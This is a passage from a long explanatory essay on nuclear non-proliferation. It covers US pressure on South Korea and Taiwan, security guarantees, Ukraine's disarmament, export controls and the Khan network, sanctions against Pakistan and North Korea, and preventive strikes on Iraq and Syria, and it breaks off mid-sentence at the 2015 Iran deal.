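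The Ford administration tried to reassure Park while it pressed him. Ford promised him in 1974 that American troops would stay, and Kissinger later blocked a Pentagon proposal to rearrange them. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were cutting down a tree in the border zone, the United States sent bombers and warships to the area while its soldiers finished cutting it down. Hayes and colleagues think that such displays of commitment were the main reason Park backed down. But this show of force came seven months after he gave up the French plant, so it can help explain only the later suspension of Project 890. The threat to the reactor credits better fits the timing of his decision to give up the plant.

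The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter won the presidency in November 1976 after promising to withdraw American forces from South Korea, and within a week of taking office he ordered a plan to remove the nuclear weapons too. South Korean officials began talking publicly about a nuclear option, and missile work resumed in September 1977. Carter wanted Park to be warned that building a bomb would end the security relationship, but as Lanoszka points out, the threat meant little when the troops were already due to leave. Still, the renewed interest seems to have been limited, as the CIA found no evidence of weapon design, enrichment, reprocessing or stockpiling in June 1978. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal. South Korean scientists carried out an undeclared plutonium experiment in the early 1980s, which suggests that American pressure had stopped the programme without ending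 all interest in the technology.

### Taiwan: a second confrontation without a treaty

Taiwan began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, of the same type that had supplied India's plutonium, and started it in 1973. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States, but the United States was moving closer to China, Taiwan's main enemy. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and the United States removed its nuclear weapons from Taiwan in 1974.

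In 1976 American officials learned that Taiwan was working on reprocessing and warned that this would jeopardise nuclear cooperation, on which Taiwan's new power stations depended for fuel. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to give up reprocessing. American experts who inspected Taiwan's facilities were not satisfied, and in 1977 Washington demanded that Taiwan close its reprocessing laboratory and shut down the research reactor while the two sides agreed on tighter controls. Taiwan complied, and later restarted the reactor under restrictions.

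The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and let the defence treaty that had guaranteed Taiwan's security lapse at the start of 1980. A new American law, the Taiwan Relations Act, provided for arms sales but did not oblige the United States to fight for Taiwan. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed work on separating plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988 with evidence of the programme. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. The United States demanded that his successor, Lee Teng-hui, close the reactor permanently, and he did.

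The United States had no treaty commitment to Taiwan left to withdraw in 1988, so a threat to end a formal guarantee can't explain this success. But Taiwan still depended on American weapons and reactor fuel, and on the hope that American forces would come to its aid. Pressure may have worked twice because the Americans found each programme early and supplied things that Taiwan could not easily buy elsewhere. Lanoszka thinks the Taiwanese and South Korean relapses show that preventing an ally from becoming interested in the bomb is much easier than removing the interest afterwards.

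### Do guarantees need threats?

South Korea and Taiwan were not unusual among American allies in considering nuclear weapons. Of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War, 12 explored or pursued them, according to Gene Gerzhoy's figures, which Miller (2016) reports in *Article Review 50*. The United States gave its strongest commitments to countries in serious danger, which had the most reason to want a bomb. Its guarantees should therefore be judged by comparing these countries with similarly threatened states that had no protector, rather than by this share alone.

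Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, compared states with and without security guarantees, using statistical data on many countries and a case study of South Korea. They concluded that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek the bomb. This supports the usual view among policymakers, although the comparison cannot by itself show why guarantees work. Allies may have held back because they felt safe or because they feared losing the guarantee.

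Gerzhoy thinks the fear of abandonment matters more than is usually recognised. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), he argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that an ally in a dangerous position will want both a guarantee and the bomb, because it can never be certain that its protector will keep its word for decades. To stop the ally from pursuing the bomb, the protector may need to threaten to withdraw its protection and also promise to maintain it if the ally complies. The threat works best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces.

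West Germany's case suggests that reassurance alone may not stop a state from wanting nuclear weapons. Its leaders were interested in them even though the country had a treaty guarantee and hundreds of thousands of American troops, and its own soldiers had physical access to American nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that weak states decide they need the bomb only when they lack an ironclad guarantee, but Miller points out that this does not explain West German interest. American policy also affected that interest, and West German leaders considered the idea again when Johnson abandoned the Multilateral Force, the proposed NATO nuclear fleet.

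Lanoszka asks of this theory why a threat of abandonment would stop an ally from seeking the bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes the ally want it. Gerzhoy answers that the threat is conditional, but this requires the ally to believe both that its protector would leave if defied and that it would otherwise stay. Carter's policy in Korea shows how easily an ally can come to doubt that its protector would stay. Miller adds that the theory doesn't specify how many troops, or how much consultation, an ally needs to feel assured.

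The evidence does not support the stronger claim that guarantees restrain allies only when joined to a threat. Fifteen of the 27 protected states never explored nuclear weapons. Some probably had little interest, some may have felt safe, and others may have expected the United States to punish them if they tried. Miller suspects that this last motive became important only in the 1970s, once the United States had acquired a reputation for doing so.

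### Ukraine: assurances without a guarantee

Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory but no ally committed to its defence. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads and several thousand shorter-range weapons remained there, nominally the world's third-largest arsenal. Ukraine's government took charge of the bases and the soldiers who guarded them. It claimed the right to block a launch but could not order one, because the launch codes stayed in Moscow.

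The shorter-range weapons went to Russia by May 1992, but Ukraine bargained for two more years over the rest. It wanted money, fuel for its power stations and protection against Russia. In January 1994 the Russian and American presidents agreed to most of the economic terms. Russia would supply reactor fuel in exchange for the warheads, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles. Ukraine got much less protection than it had asked for.

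In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, not to put economic pressure on it, and not to use force against it except in self-defence. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three countries would seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. If questions arose about the commitments, the signatories would consult one another. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because they used "guarantees" for NATO allies and did not intend to promise to fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

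Russia broke its promises in 2014 when it seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine asked for the consultations provided for in the memorandum, and Russia refused to attend. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions, and after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 they sent large quantities of weapons. They did not send troops to fight, and the memorandum did not oblige them to. Both countries had kept their promises, but this did not prevent the invasion.

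Many Ukrainians now regard disarmament as a mistake. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued against it in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993, writing that only nuclear weapons could reliably deter Russia. On this view, Ukraine's lack of launch codes was a temporary obstacle. Ukraine physically held the warheads and had experienced engineers and one of the Soviet Union's main missile factories, so it might have replaced the controls or reused the nuclear material. A small force that Russia could not be sure of destroying might have prevented an invasion.

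The opposing view is that Ukraine had warheads but no working deterrent, and could not afford to make one while its economy was collapsing. It had no plant for producing fissile material or replacing ageing warheads, which depended on Russian maintenance. Most of its long-range missiles had been built to reach the United States and were badly suited to nearby targets. If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost Western aid and probably faced sanctions, and Russia might have attacked before the new controls were ready.

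Both arguments concern what Ukraine could have done, and neither can be tested. Practical obstacles would probably have kept Ukraine from having a dependable arsenal within a few years. With more time, it might have managed one if it had accepted isolation and the risk of a Russian attack. Its leaders had a better chance of using the weapons to bargain for stronger protection, but the United States was not offering a guarantee, and holding out probably would not have produced one.

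### Doubts about American protection

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine increased demand for security guarantees. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden, which had once researched a nuclear bomb, followed in 2024. Both chose an alliance with nuclear powers over an independent arsenal. But North Korea's growing arsenal and Donald Trump's statements about allies that do not pay enough for their defence have led governments to ask how far they can rely on the United States.

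Most South Koreans favour a national bomb. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) cites a survey in which nearly 77 per cent thought the country needed its own nuclear weapons programme, and later polls have found similar majorities. Support falls when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the American alliance, which suggests that the old threat still has some effect. The government has been more cautious than the public. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility of a bomb in January 2023, but in April he reaffirmed the country's treaty commitments in a declaration that gave South Korea a larger role in consultations on American nuclear planning. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has also rejected a South Korean bomb.

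The United States has meanwhile become more willing to let South Korea have the technology. In November 2025 it said it supported a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes, and approved the country's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Fifty years earlier it had treated one small reprocessing plant as a danger to the whole region. The United States would also find it harder to repeat its methods of 1975, because South Korea now builds and exports reactors and no longer needs American loans to buy them. Its remaining sources of leverage are trade and the alliance itself.

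European governments have mostly looked for additional protectors. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country should explore its nuclear options. That July France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain under separate national control. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered European allies a role in French nuclear exercises and the chance to host French nuclear-capable aircraft temporarily, though France alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

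These arrangements could supplement the American guarantee but would struggle to replace it. France and Britain have far fewer warheads than Russia, although deterrence does not require equal numbers. The larger difficulty is that a German or Polish government would have to believe that a French president would risk Paris for its sake. Park had the same difficulty with the Americans, and France has far fewer troops than the United States to station abroad as evidence of its commitment. If Lanoszka is right about what allies watch, a sudden withdrawal of American forces from Europe would do more than any speech to revive interest in national nuclear weapons.

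## India, Pakistan and North Korea: export controls and sanctions

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water, which let it run on natural uranium. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and called the explosion peaceful, so it could claim that it had broken no promise. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes a record of Kissinger, the American secretary of state, telling Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

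The treaty's rule on exports covered nuclear material and equipment but not technology, and it did not discourage suppliers from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that accepted inspections. A committee of exporters under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, had written a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards. France, a major exporter outside the treaty, did not belong to the committee. American officials feared that other suppliers would ignore the list if France sold the same goods without safeguards.

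Kissinger chose a small, secret meeting of the leading exporters over a large public conference, and he included the Soviet Union from the start. French diplomats worried that other countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and that France would be isolated within it. Kissinger promised that the group would decide only by consensus, and France joined. Japan and West Germany would probably have stayed out otherwise. But consensus meant that no rule could go further than the most reluctant member would accept. France opposed making buyers put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, so the early guidelines did not require it.

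The seven founders of what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They approved their first guidelines in 1975, and the IAEA published a later version in 1978. Members promised to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, to consult one another about sensitive sales and to demand safeguards on everything on their own trigger list. The guidelines are voluntary and have never been binding under international law. West Germany had already agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, and it resisted the Carter administration's pressure to cancel, according to research that Gavin and colleagues discuss.

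### How export controls cause delay

A state that cannot buy a complete enrichment plant may try to build one from parts. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter and heavier isotopes. Each machine separates very little, so a plant needs thousands of them running reliably for years. In the 1970s only a few companies, nearly all in industrial countries, could make the most demanding components or the machine tools that produce them. If those companies refuse to sell, the state has to learn to make the goods itself or accept worse ones that fail more often, and either choice delays the program. Controls on the ordinary steel and concrete that a plant also needs would achieve nothing, because anyone can supply them.

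The suppliers stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about what to do next, and for over a decade the United States pressed individual members to block particular sales. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which showed the suppliers that their trigger list was too short. Iraq had bought industrial goods that were not on the list and used them to make items that were. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* gives this tactic as the reason for a second list. In 1992 the group adopted controls on dual-use goods, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help to make a weapon. The new list had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

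*The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, explains that the two lists carry different conditions. To import goods on the trigger list, a non-nuclear state must now accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, a rule France once opposed. For dual-use goods, it needs safeguards only at the nuclear facility receiving them. This condition is looser because dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers, are so common that a ban on selling them without full safeguards would have hurt many ordinary manufacturers.

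Delay prevents a bomb only if the state loses interest in the meantime or other governments use the time to change its mind. George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, judged early on that the 1975 guidelines had closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons with its own resources.

### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan began its weapons programme in January 1972, a month after losing a war with India. It first tried to obtain plutonium, and ordered a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both countries to cancel the order, and France withdrew from the contract in 1978. By then Pakistan was well advanced on another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment.

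Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriched uranium for Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The job gave him access to centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen designs and soon headed a laboratory that was building an enrichment plant. The laboratory bought parts from many European firms. Export rules at the time covered complete plants better than parts, and several governments were slow to stop the sales. China also helped Pakistan and, by most accounts, gave it a bomb design.

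Kincade (1995), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, dates Pakistan's first prototype to about 1987, 11 years before the country's first test. The programme had taken about 15 years to produce that prototype. Export controls probably slowed it, but Pakistan was also poor and short of trained engineers, so nobody can say by how much.

In the late 1980s Khan and his associates began selling the kind of nuclear technology they had learned to procure. Iran received centrifuge designs and parts, which started its enrichment programme. North Korea received centrifuges and designs in the 1990s, and Pakistan obtained North Korean missile technology in the same decade, though people still dispute whether one was payment for the other. From 1997 Libya, the largest customer, bought centrifuges, equipment for a full enrichment plant and a bomb design. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological,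 Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* also lists Iraq as a customer, but Iraq did not take up the known offer, made in 1990.

Libya never got a plant working, and much of what it had bought was still in boxes when it gave up the programme. Khan's network could supply designs and machinery, but not the engineers that Libya lacked. Iran and North Korea had stronger technical workforces and made much better use of what they received.

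American and British intelligence agencies had been watching Khan's network for years. In October 2003 the two governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya was already in secret talks with both governments. In December it announced that it would abandon its programme, and its records helped identify Khan's suppliers. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without official approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, kept him under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him.

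The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no way to stop a seller like Khan, because it only coordinated the export policies of governments that had agreed to restrain their sales, and Pakistan was not a member. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 to try to fill this gap. The resolution requires every state to set up export controls and to outlaw helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but many governments have been slow to carry it out.

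### The 2008 exemption for India

According to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, members of the group regarded India and Pakistan as main targets of their controls from the beginning. In September 2008 they exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear activities under safeguards. The United States had proposed the exemption after announcing plans with India in 2005 for civil nuclear trade. It saw India as a partner against China's growing power and a large market for reactors.

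India promised to separate its civil reactors from its military ones, accept safeguards on 14 of its 22 power reactors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing, but it did not have to stop making weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter conditions. The group still worked by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the decision, but they gave way after heavy American lobbying.

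Supporters argued that India had possessed the bomb for decades and would not give it up, that unlike Pakistan it had not sold the technology, and that the deal would open more of its reactors to inspection. Critics replied that India would get the civil trade that other countries had received for renouncing the bomb, and that imported fuel would let it reserve more of its own scarce uranium for weapons. The National Security Archive says the exemption "haunts the nonproliferation regime". Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China then built more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older agreement allowed this.

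No other country has built a bomb since 2008, so any damage has not increased the number of nuclear states. But the states that wrote the rule set it aside for a country they wanted as a partner, which makes it harder to present export controls as a neutral standard.

### American sanctions laws

The US Congress responded to the new risks with laws that limited presidents' discretion. Under the Symington Amendment of 1976, the United States cuts off economic and military aid to countries that trade in enrichment technology without full safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended this to reprocessing technology and to nuclear tests by states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers. Congress later added wider financial and trade penalties. A president who receives reliable information about a violation must make a formal determination and cannot simply ignore the law, according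 to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Some laws allow waivers, but the president has to justify them.

These laws made the threat of punishment more believable. Before them, an American ally that wanted the bomb could hope that a president would value its friendship more than non-proliferation. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, the political scientist Nicholas Miller writes that the United States had no sustained record of imposing such penalties at that time.

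The sanctions it went on to impose mostly failed. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller counts 22 cases of sanctions against weapons programmes already under way (discussed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). Three succeeded, or about 14 per cent. The failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

### The states that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such a count misses most of what the policy achieved, because leaders consider the likely penalty before they start a weapons programme. A country that depends heavily on the United States has a lot to lose, so if it believes the threat, it never starts a programme and is never sanctioned. The countries that go ahead are mostly those that have little to lose or want the bomb enough to accept the penalty, so sanctions against them usually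 fail. This is a selection effect, since the sanctioned countries are not typical of all the countries the policy influenced.

Suppose that 20 governments want nuclear weapons and the threat of sanctions persuades 16 of them not to start a programme. The other four start one and continue after sanctions are imposed. Sanctions would have failed in all four cases where they were imposed, even though the policy had prevented 16 of the 20 programmes.

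Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, including those that never started a nuclear programme. He asked whether countries that depended more on the United States for trade, economic and military aid, or the presence of American troops were less likely to pursue the bomb. If the threat of sanctions deterred countries, dependence should have made a difference mainly after Congress had made the threat credible, so his analysis separates the years after 1976 from those before. He also compiled a data set of American sanctions episodes and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

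Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s the only governments to pursue nuclear weapons had been inward-looking ones with few ties to the United States. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to Brown University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*.

South Korea and Taiwan both gave in to pressure after they had started nuclear weapons programs, and the theory can explain both cases. They began before the new laws, when they had less reason to expect punishment, so they underestimated the risk. Sanctions can also change a government's mind if they are much heavier than it expected, for instance because many other countries join in.

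This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because several things changed in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the suppliers group began meeting in 1975. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, points out that a statistical marker for the years after 1970 would overlap so much with Miller's marker for the years after 1976 that a model could hardly separate their effects. Miller replies that the treaty was not enough by itself, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976. His results also hold when he accounts for whether each country had ratified the treaty.

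Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether the suppliers group could have produced the decline. Miller answers that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others have. Export controls applied to both groups, so they do not easily explain the difference. This is a good argument against giving export controls most of the credit. It is weaker against the possibility that the aligned countries held back because their alliances reassured them, since many of the countries with the most to lose from American sanctions also had American protection.

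Some evidence suggests that the suppliers' policies also improved. Miller notes that America's European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt before 1980. He finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer since then. Private firms could still sell a great deal, as Khan's network shows, but a country could no longer openly order a whole plant from a European ally of the United States, as Pakistan had done in the 1970s.

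Kincade gives outside pressure less credit for the decline. By 1995 the technology had become easier to obtain, yet fewer countries were trying to get it. He thought governments had realized that a usable nuclear force was far more expensive and politically troublesome than a single prototype. India and Pakistan were among his examples of restraint, but both tested weapons three years later. His argument could still explain why many other countries did not want to start a weapons program, which left little for American threats to deter there.

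### Pressure on Pakistan gives way to the Afghan war

Pakistan received American aid, so the threat of losing it should have had some effect. In April 1979 the United States invoked the Symington Amendment to cut off most of that aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, the United States wanted Pakistan's help in arming the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years, and Congress authorised a waiver of the amendment.

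Congress tried to keep some pressure on Pakistan with the Pressler Amendment of 1985, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Bush declined to certify again. The aid stopped about three years after the date Kincade gives for Pakistan's first prototype.

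Miller does not regard this as evidence that the United States had abandoned non-proliferation, since it needed Pakistan's help to fight the Soviet Union. The historian Jayita Sarkar objects in her review, much as Nuti does, that a policy that gives way to other interests is selective in practice. She adds that Carter waived the rules to keep reactor fuel flowing to India, and that American officials overlooked the risks of Iraq's reactor during its war with Iran. Her objection is persuasive in Pakistan's case because, whatever American officials intended, Pakistan faced little penalty for its nuclear work in the years when it was approaching a bomb.

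The aid might have persuaded Pakistan to hold back if it had been conditional on doing so. Andrew Coe argues that Pakistan expected to receive American benefits whether or not it stopped its nuclear program, so it had no reason to stop for them. Miller thinks a larger offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. The United States had never promised to defend Pakistan against India, the threat that mattered most to Pakistan's leaders.

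India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed about two weeks later. President Clinton imposed sanctions on both, as the Glenn Amendment required, but Congress soon changed the law to make them easier to lift. Later in 1998 it let him waive many of them for one year, and in 1999 it gave the president indefinite authority to waive all the sanctions on the two countries under the Glenn, Symington and Pressler amendments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). In September 2001 the United States again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining penalties on both countries.

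### North Korea: every measure fails

North Korea had far less to lose, because the United States had sanctioned it since the Korean War began in 1950, had almost no trade with it and gave it no military protection. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision. The spent fuel it removed from its Yongbyon reactor a year later contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States considered bombing the site before former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and helped restart negotiations.

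In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and eventually to dismantle them. It also stopped work on two larger reactors. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two power reactors less suited to producing weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The United States also agreed to ease sanctions and move towards normal relations.

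The agreement froze plutonium production for eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced material for many more bombs. But neither side fully honored it. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal. Fuel deliveries often came late, construction fell years behind, and the United States did little to ease sanctions before 2000. North Korea secretly sought enrichment technology with Khan's help. In the CNAS article, Miller says that this violated the spirit of the deal but came after American delays. Bell (2023) identifies political consensus within the United States as one reason other governments have been able to rely on its nuclear bargains, but the Agreed Framework lacked that consensus almost from the start.

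The agreement collapsed quickly after American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. The United States and its partners suspended fuel oil shipments, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It then separated the plutonium in the stored reactor fuel. After several rounds of talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea promised in 2005 to disarm, but the talks produced no lasting agreement. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006.

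The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, at first on arms, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury items. By the end of 2017, after five more nuclear tests and many missile launches, it had also banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and capped imports of refined oil. Peksen (2020), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, finds that economic pressure has had no major effect on the regime's stability or its nuclear programme. He attributes this largely to the methods the Kim family's government has used at home to withstand foreign pressure.

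China's position also limited the sanctions. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade, and although it voted for the UN measures, it did not want its neighbor's government to collapse. American and Soviet cooperation had helped to enforce the treaty during the Cold War, but the major powers did not cooperate as dependably on North Korea. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance.

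Sanctions may have slowed North Korea's nuclear programme and made it more expensive, but the country still built a substantial arsenal. It had about 60 warheads at the start of 2026, roughly ten more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier.

Miller also argues that a threat of sanctions gives a government reason to comply only if it expects compliance to bring relief. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, yet the sanctions remained and the United States invaded in 2003. The United States also reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. Libya got sanctions relief for giving up its programme, but eight years later NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and then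 attacked it.

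## Iraq, Syria and Iran: military action against nuclear programmes

A government that does not trust sanctions or export controls to stop a rival can try to destroy the plants that would make the rival's fissile material. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Strategists call such attacks preventive because the threat may be years away. A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that seems imminent, and is easier to justify as self-defence.

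The argument for prevention is that a state is much harder to stop once it has the bomb, so even a few years of delay may be worth fighting for. But bombing destroys buildings while leaving most of the engineers alive, and it gives their government another reason to want a weapon. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, adds that waiting may bring a less drastic solution, such as a change of regime or a settlement like Libya's.

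### Osirak and its effect on Iraq

In the mid-1970s France agreed to build Iraq a research reactor called Osirak, at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make plutonium. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

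Even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, Iraq probably would not have used the reactor to build a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France could have cut off the fuel if it caught Iraq cheating. Supporters of the raid nonetheless credit it for Iraq's lack of a bomb at the time of the invasion. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the former head of Israel's air force for making his job easier.

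Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. According to *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, Saddam committed himself to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

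Saddam might have started a weapons programme even without Israel's 1981 raid, since he was already at war with Iran and had already shown interest in the bomb. The Iraqi sources are better evidence of what changed after the attack than of what he would have done without it. But they are strong evidence against the claim that the raid stopped Iraq. The programme was larger and closer to a bomb in 1990 than in 1981, and it ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war.

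### What inspectors found after the 1991 war

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. American planners had begun the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified about twenty. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used for its first bombs and then abandoned as wasteful. It was also testing centrifuges and designing a weapon. After invading Kuwait, it had begun a crash effort to make one bomb from its research reactors' highly enriched fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. The inspectors supervised the destruction of equipment and buildings that the bombing had missed.

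The findings embarrassed the IAEA because some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site its inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors had no routine right to look inside the buildings next to the ones they checked.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for the Additional Protocol to address this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment and any fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which show whether anyone has handled uranium nearby and how highly enriched it was.

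The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that without the Additional Protocol the agency cannot give "credible assurance" that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, applied it voluntarily until 2006 and never ratified it.

### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. In April 2008 American intelligence officials said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to North Korea's own at Yongbyon. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb the site, partly because his intelligence agencies had found no plant for separating plutonium. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared away the ruins. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one.

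Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it tried to build another reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened. Complaining loudly would have drawn attention to a secret reactor that broke Syria's safeguards agreement. Syria also lacked the skills to start again alone. It had depended on North Korea for the reactor's design and much of its construction, whereas Iraq had a large corps of nuclear scientists in 1981. From 2011 a civil war occupied Assad's government, and Islamic State later captured the area around the site. Nobody can tell how much of Syria's restraint came from the strike rather than the war, but the strike removed the only known route to a Syrian bomb and did Israel little harm.

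### When states choose to attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. An attack was more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

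Their estimate for previous violent conflict was 2.845, almost three times its standard error of 1.006, a result that would rarely arise by chance. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases. According to an article in Good Authority, a political science site, most attacks took place during wars already under way. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were the only two in peacetime when the article appeared.

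Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation didn't deter attackers. Governments were more likely to attack when they believed the target country might use the bomb or otherwise behave aggressively. So they may attack where doing so is most dangerous. The study doesn't measure whether attacks work.

### Iran: limits by agreement

Iran's nuclear programme gave attackers far more to destroy than Iraq's or Syria's. Iran built its first centrifuges from designs that Khan's network sold it, and in 2002 exiles revealed the enrichment plant it was building at Natanz. Western governments and the IAEA believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. Over the next decade it installed about 19,000 centrifuges, some of them inside a mountain at Fordow. A computer virus, which most experts attribute to the United States and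 Israel, broke perhaps a thousand centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In exchange for relief from sanctions, it accepted these limits:

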